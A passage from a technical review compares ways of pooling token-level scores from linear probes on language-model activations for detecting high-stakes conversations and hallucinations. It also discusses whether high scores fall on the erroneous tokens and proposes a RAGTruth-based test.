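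- Mean: the average of θ · x over all tokens
- Maximum: the highest θ · x
- Last token: θ · x at the end of the text
- Maximum of rolling means: the highest average of θ · x over any 40 consecutive tokens
- Softmax: a weighted average of θ · x, with weights that rise with θ · x itself
- Attention: a weighted average of θ · x, with weights from a second set of learned parameters

The last of these is conjunctive pooling with softmax weights, so each token's exact contribution is its weight times its score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) uses several such calculations in parallel and adds the results, so a token's total contribution is the sum of its contributions to each calculation.

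The attention, softmax and mean methods performed best, with similar results, while using the last token did consistently badly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on the whole conversation, which favours methods that use every token. Taking the maximum came close to the best methods on a set of medical dialogues, where a few specific words may be enough to show that the stakes are high.

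By contrast, Fujikawa and Sato found the maximum best in almost every setting, but their model takes a separate maximum for each of 256 features, while McKenzie and colleagues take one maximum over finished scores. The order of steps also matters, since the maximum did worse than the mean in 9 of 12 settings when Fujikawa and Sato applied it to the raw activations before computing any features.

Other comparisons are just as mixed. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found the last token best for recognising text about environmental topics, and the maximum best for social topics and corporate governance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that taking the maximum score lowered the AUROC in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 for truthfulness. However, that study trained its probes on last tokens and then applied them to every token,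 so the result mainly shows that such probes don't transfer well to other positions. Heatmaps made with them may therefore show meaningless scores in the middle of a text.

Learned weights can also become too concentrated. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) reports that softmax pooling often concentrated the weight on a single token, and that the plain average also did poorly, apparently because it couldn't filter out uninformative tokens. The softmax probe of McKenzie and colleagues divides the scores by 5 before computing the weights, which spreads the weights more evenly.

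### Better detection and correct location

None of these AUROC figures measures whether the high scores fall on the right tokens. Niu and colleagues show the selected tokens for one hallucinated answer and one correct answer, and those for the hallucinated answer are close to the wrong words. They acknowledge that a selected token may lie anywhere near the answer, and their penalty on differences between neighbouring tokens encourages this. Fujikawa and Sato leave locating errors to future work.

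McKenzie and colleagues examined two of their probe's mistakes. In one text that the probe wrongly classified as low-stakes, the word "jammer" had a high score, but most of the attention went to "research" and "purposes", which had low scores. Explaining this mistake requires the scores as well as the attention weights. In the other case, the probe wrongly flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors. Removing the word "emergency" changed the classification. Because this test removes the word from the text itself, it accounts for the word's influence on later activations, but it is a single hand-picked example.

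Studies that measure how well a detector locates errors usually also train it on labels that mark where the errors are. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) trains a detector on token labels and reports its AUROC and F1 for single tokens. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) gets its token labels from other language models, which mark the false fragments. Good results from such detectors don't show that labels on whole answers are enough to learn which tokens are false.

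Data for a direct test already exist in RAGTruth, a collection of answers with the hallucinated passages marked. *LEMON* (2026) extends the collection to three more language models, using a fourth to mark the passages. Someone could train HaMI or a mean-pooled probe on one label per answer, then compare its token scores with the marked passages, as Angelidis and Lapata did for sentences.

Such a test would need care with the tokens just after a mistake. *LEMON* counts a token as incorrect only if it overlaps a marked passage, so a high score on the full stop after "Sydney" would count as a false alarm, even if the activation there correctly reflects the error. Changing "Sydney" to "Canberra" and rerunning the language model would help to show whether it does. If the score at the full stop fell, the evidence had come from the earlier word.
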